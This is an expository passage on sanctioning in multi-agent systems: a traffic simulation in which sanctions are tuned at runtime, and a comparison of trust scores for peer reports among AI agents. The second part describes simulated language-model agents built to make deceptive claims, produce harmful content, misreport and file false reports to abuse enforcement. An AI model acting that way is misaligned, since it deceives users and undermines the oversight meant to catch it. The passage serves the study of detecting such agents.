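Raising the sanction from 1 to 2 achieves nothing here, while raising it from 2 to 3 deters 60% of the agents. The actual violation rate may be lower, because a driver who wants to speed can't do so in a traffic jam.

A sanction of 4 would stop every violation, but that may not be what the enforcer needs. A norm usually serves another goal, such as smooth traffic, and full compliance can fail to achieve that goal or even hinder it. The program therefore learns from experience whether the goal is met more often when agents obey the norm or when they violate it.

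Dell’Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz, in *Runtime Revision of Sanctions in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, extended the method to several norms at once. The program repeats four steps:

1. It applies the current sanctions and records the traffic conditions, whether drivers obey each norm, and whether the system meets its goals.
2. It uses these records to train a Bayesian network, a model that estimates how likely the goals are under each combination of conditions, compliance and violations.
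3. If the system meets its goals too rarely, the program finds the conditions in which it does worst and works out whether more or fewer violations of each norm would help.
4. It looks for the closest set of sanctions it hasn't tried whose expected limits on violations fit that advice.

The test used a traffic simulator in which cars drove around a two-lane ring road. One norm set a speed limit and the other a minimum distance between cars. The goals were to keep lap times short and to keep the number of cars at a standstill low. Some drivers would accept a sanction of up to 2 for violating each norm, some would accept up to 1, and some would accept none.

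The researchers ran twelve experiments, combining three mixes of drivers with four versions of the norms. Each sanction could be 0, 1, 2 or 3, and the program could set different sanctions for light traffic with an obstacle and for heavy traffic without one, which gave 4⁴ = 256 combinations. Between 3 and 96 of these were good enough, depending on the experiment.

They compared six ways of carrying out the third step. The one that did best on average calculates how far the violation rates of both norms would have to change together. In the hardest experiment, where only 3 combinations were good enough, it found one after an average of 12 revisions, while the other five needed between 21 and 52. Trying combinations at random without repeating any would take about 63. When 96 combinations were good enough, all six methods needed between 1.1 and 1.4 revisions, compared with about 1.6 at random.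 The method is therefore most useful when good combinations are rare.

The simulation leaves out problems that a real enforcer would face, because Dell'Anna and colleagues assume that the program has accurate data on the drivers' budgets, that these budgets don't change, and that monitoring detects every violation. A real driver who expects to escape half the fines might speed even if he wouldn't do so when sure of being fined. In the simulation, a fined driver also couldn't be fined again for violating the same norm until he had completed a full lap. He could therefore pay once and speed for the whole lap, which made the fine even more like a price.

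### When the enforcer relies on reports

A platform with many agents may be unable to monitor everything itself, so it may let the agents report one another. Agents may misuse such a sanctioning system for their own advantage, and honest agents make mistakes, so the enforcer has to decide how much to trust each report.

*Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* compares five ways of doing this in three simulated environments:

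- Marketing agents post advertisements on social media and compete for users' votes. They must not make deceptive claims.
- Chatbots answer the same request and compete for users' preference. They must not produce harmful content or violate anyone's privacy.
- Fishing agents share a lake in which the fish reproduce. They must fish sustainably and report honestly.

Half the agents in each simulation were likely to break the norms because of either their training or their prompts. The sanction was removal from the environment, after which the agent earned nothing more.

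The simplest method removes every agent that someone reports. Another has a small language model check each report first. A stricter version also removes any agent that files a false report, so an agent can be removed for one honest mistake.

The remaining two methods give each agent a reliability score based on its earlier reports. If v of its reports proved accurate and f proved false, the score is

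(2 + v) / (3 + v + f)

A new agent therefore starts with a score of 2/3. When an agent reports another, the reporter's score counts towards a total for the reported agent, and the platform checks the case once the total reaches 2/3. A single report from a new agent is enough to trigger a check, but an agent with a lower score needs others to report the same agent too.

In the fifth method, each false report counts for more than the one before. The method replaces f with k · (1 + 2 + … + f), where k sets how severe the penalty is. The table uses k = 3 and an agent with no accurate reports.

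| False reports | Simple score | Escalating score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.10 |

An agent with one false report and ten accurate ones would still have an escalating score of 0.75, so the platform would keep checking each of its reports. The growing penalty applies only to false reports. An agent that violates another norm is removed the first time the platform confirms the violation.

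The researchers tested each method in twelve settings, which combined the three environments with four kinds of norm-breaking agents. They measured the share of violators that the platform removed and the share of compliant agents that it removed by mistake. They combined these rates into a single score, where 1 means the method does no better than chance.

| Method | Lowest score in 12 settings | Highest score |
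|---|---|---|
| Remove every reported agent | 0.74 | 3.14 |
| Check each report | 0.92 | 5.07 |
| Check, and remove agents that file false reports | 0.72 | 6.83 |
| Simple reliability score | 1.25 | 7.65 |
| Escalating reliability score | 1.77 | 4.47 |

The escalating score never had the highest result overall, but it came first or second in eleven of the twelve settings. It is the safest choice for a designer who doesn't know what kind of agents will join. In one marketing test, removing agents for false reports caught about as many violators by the end as the escalating score did, but mistakenly removed roughly twice as many compliant agents.

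A language model labeled which agents had really violated a norm. Its labels matched those of a more expensive model in 81% to 89% of cases, so the error rates are approximate. The comparison measures which agents the platform removes, but not whether the threat of removal makes an agent more likely to comply.

Punishing compliant agents by mistake weakens the threat of a sanction. Suppose an agent loses 100 points when it is removed, and the platform removes 60% of violators but also 40% of compliant agents. Violating the norm then adds only 20 points to an agent's expected loss, because a compliant agent already loses 40 on average. If the platform mistakenly removed only 10% of compliant agents, a violation would add 50 points, with the same sanction and the same chance of catching violators. An agent that predicts its sanctions well should respond to this difference, so a tester can add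 a matched trial that changes only the risk of punishment for compliant agents.
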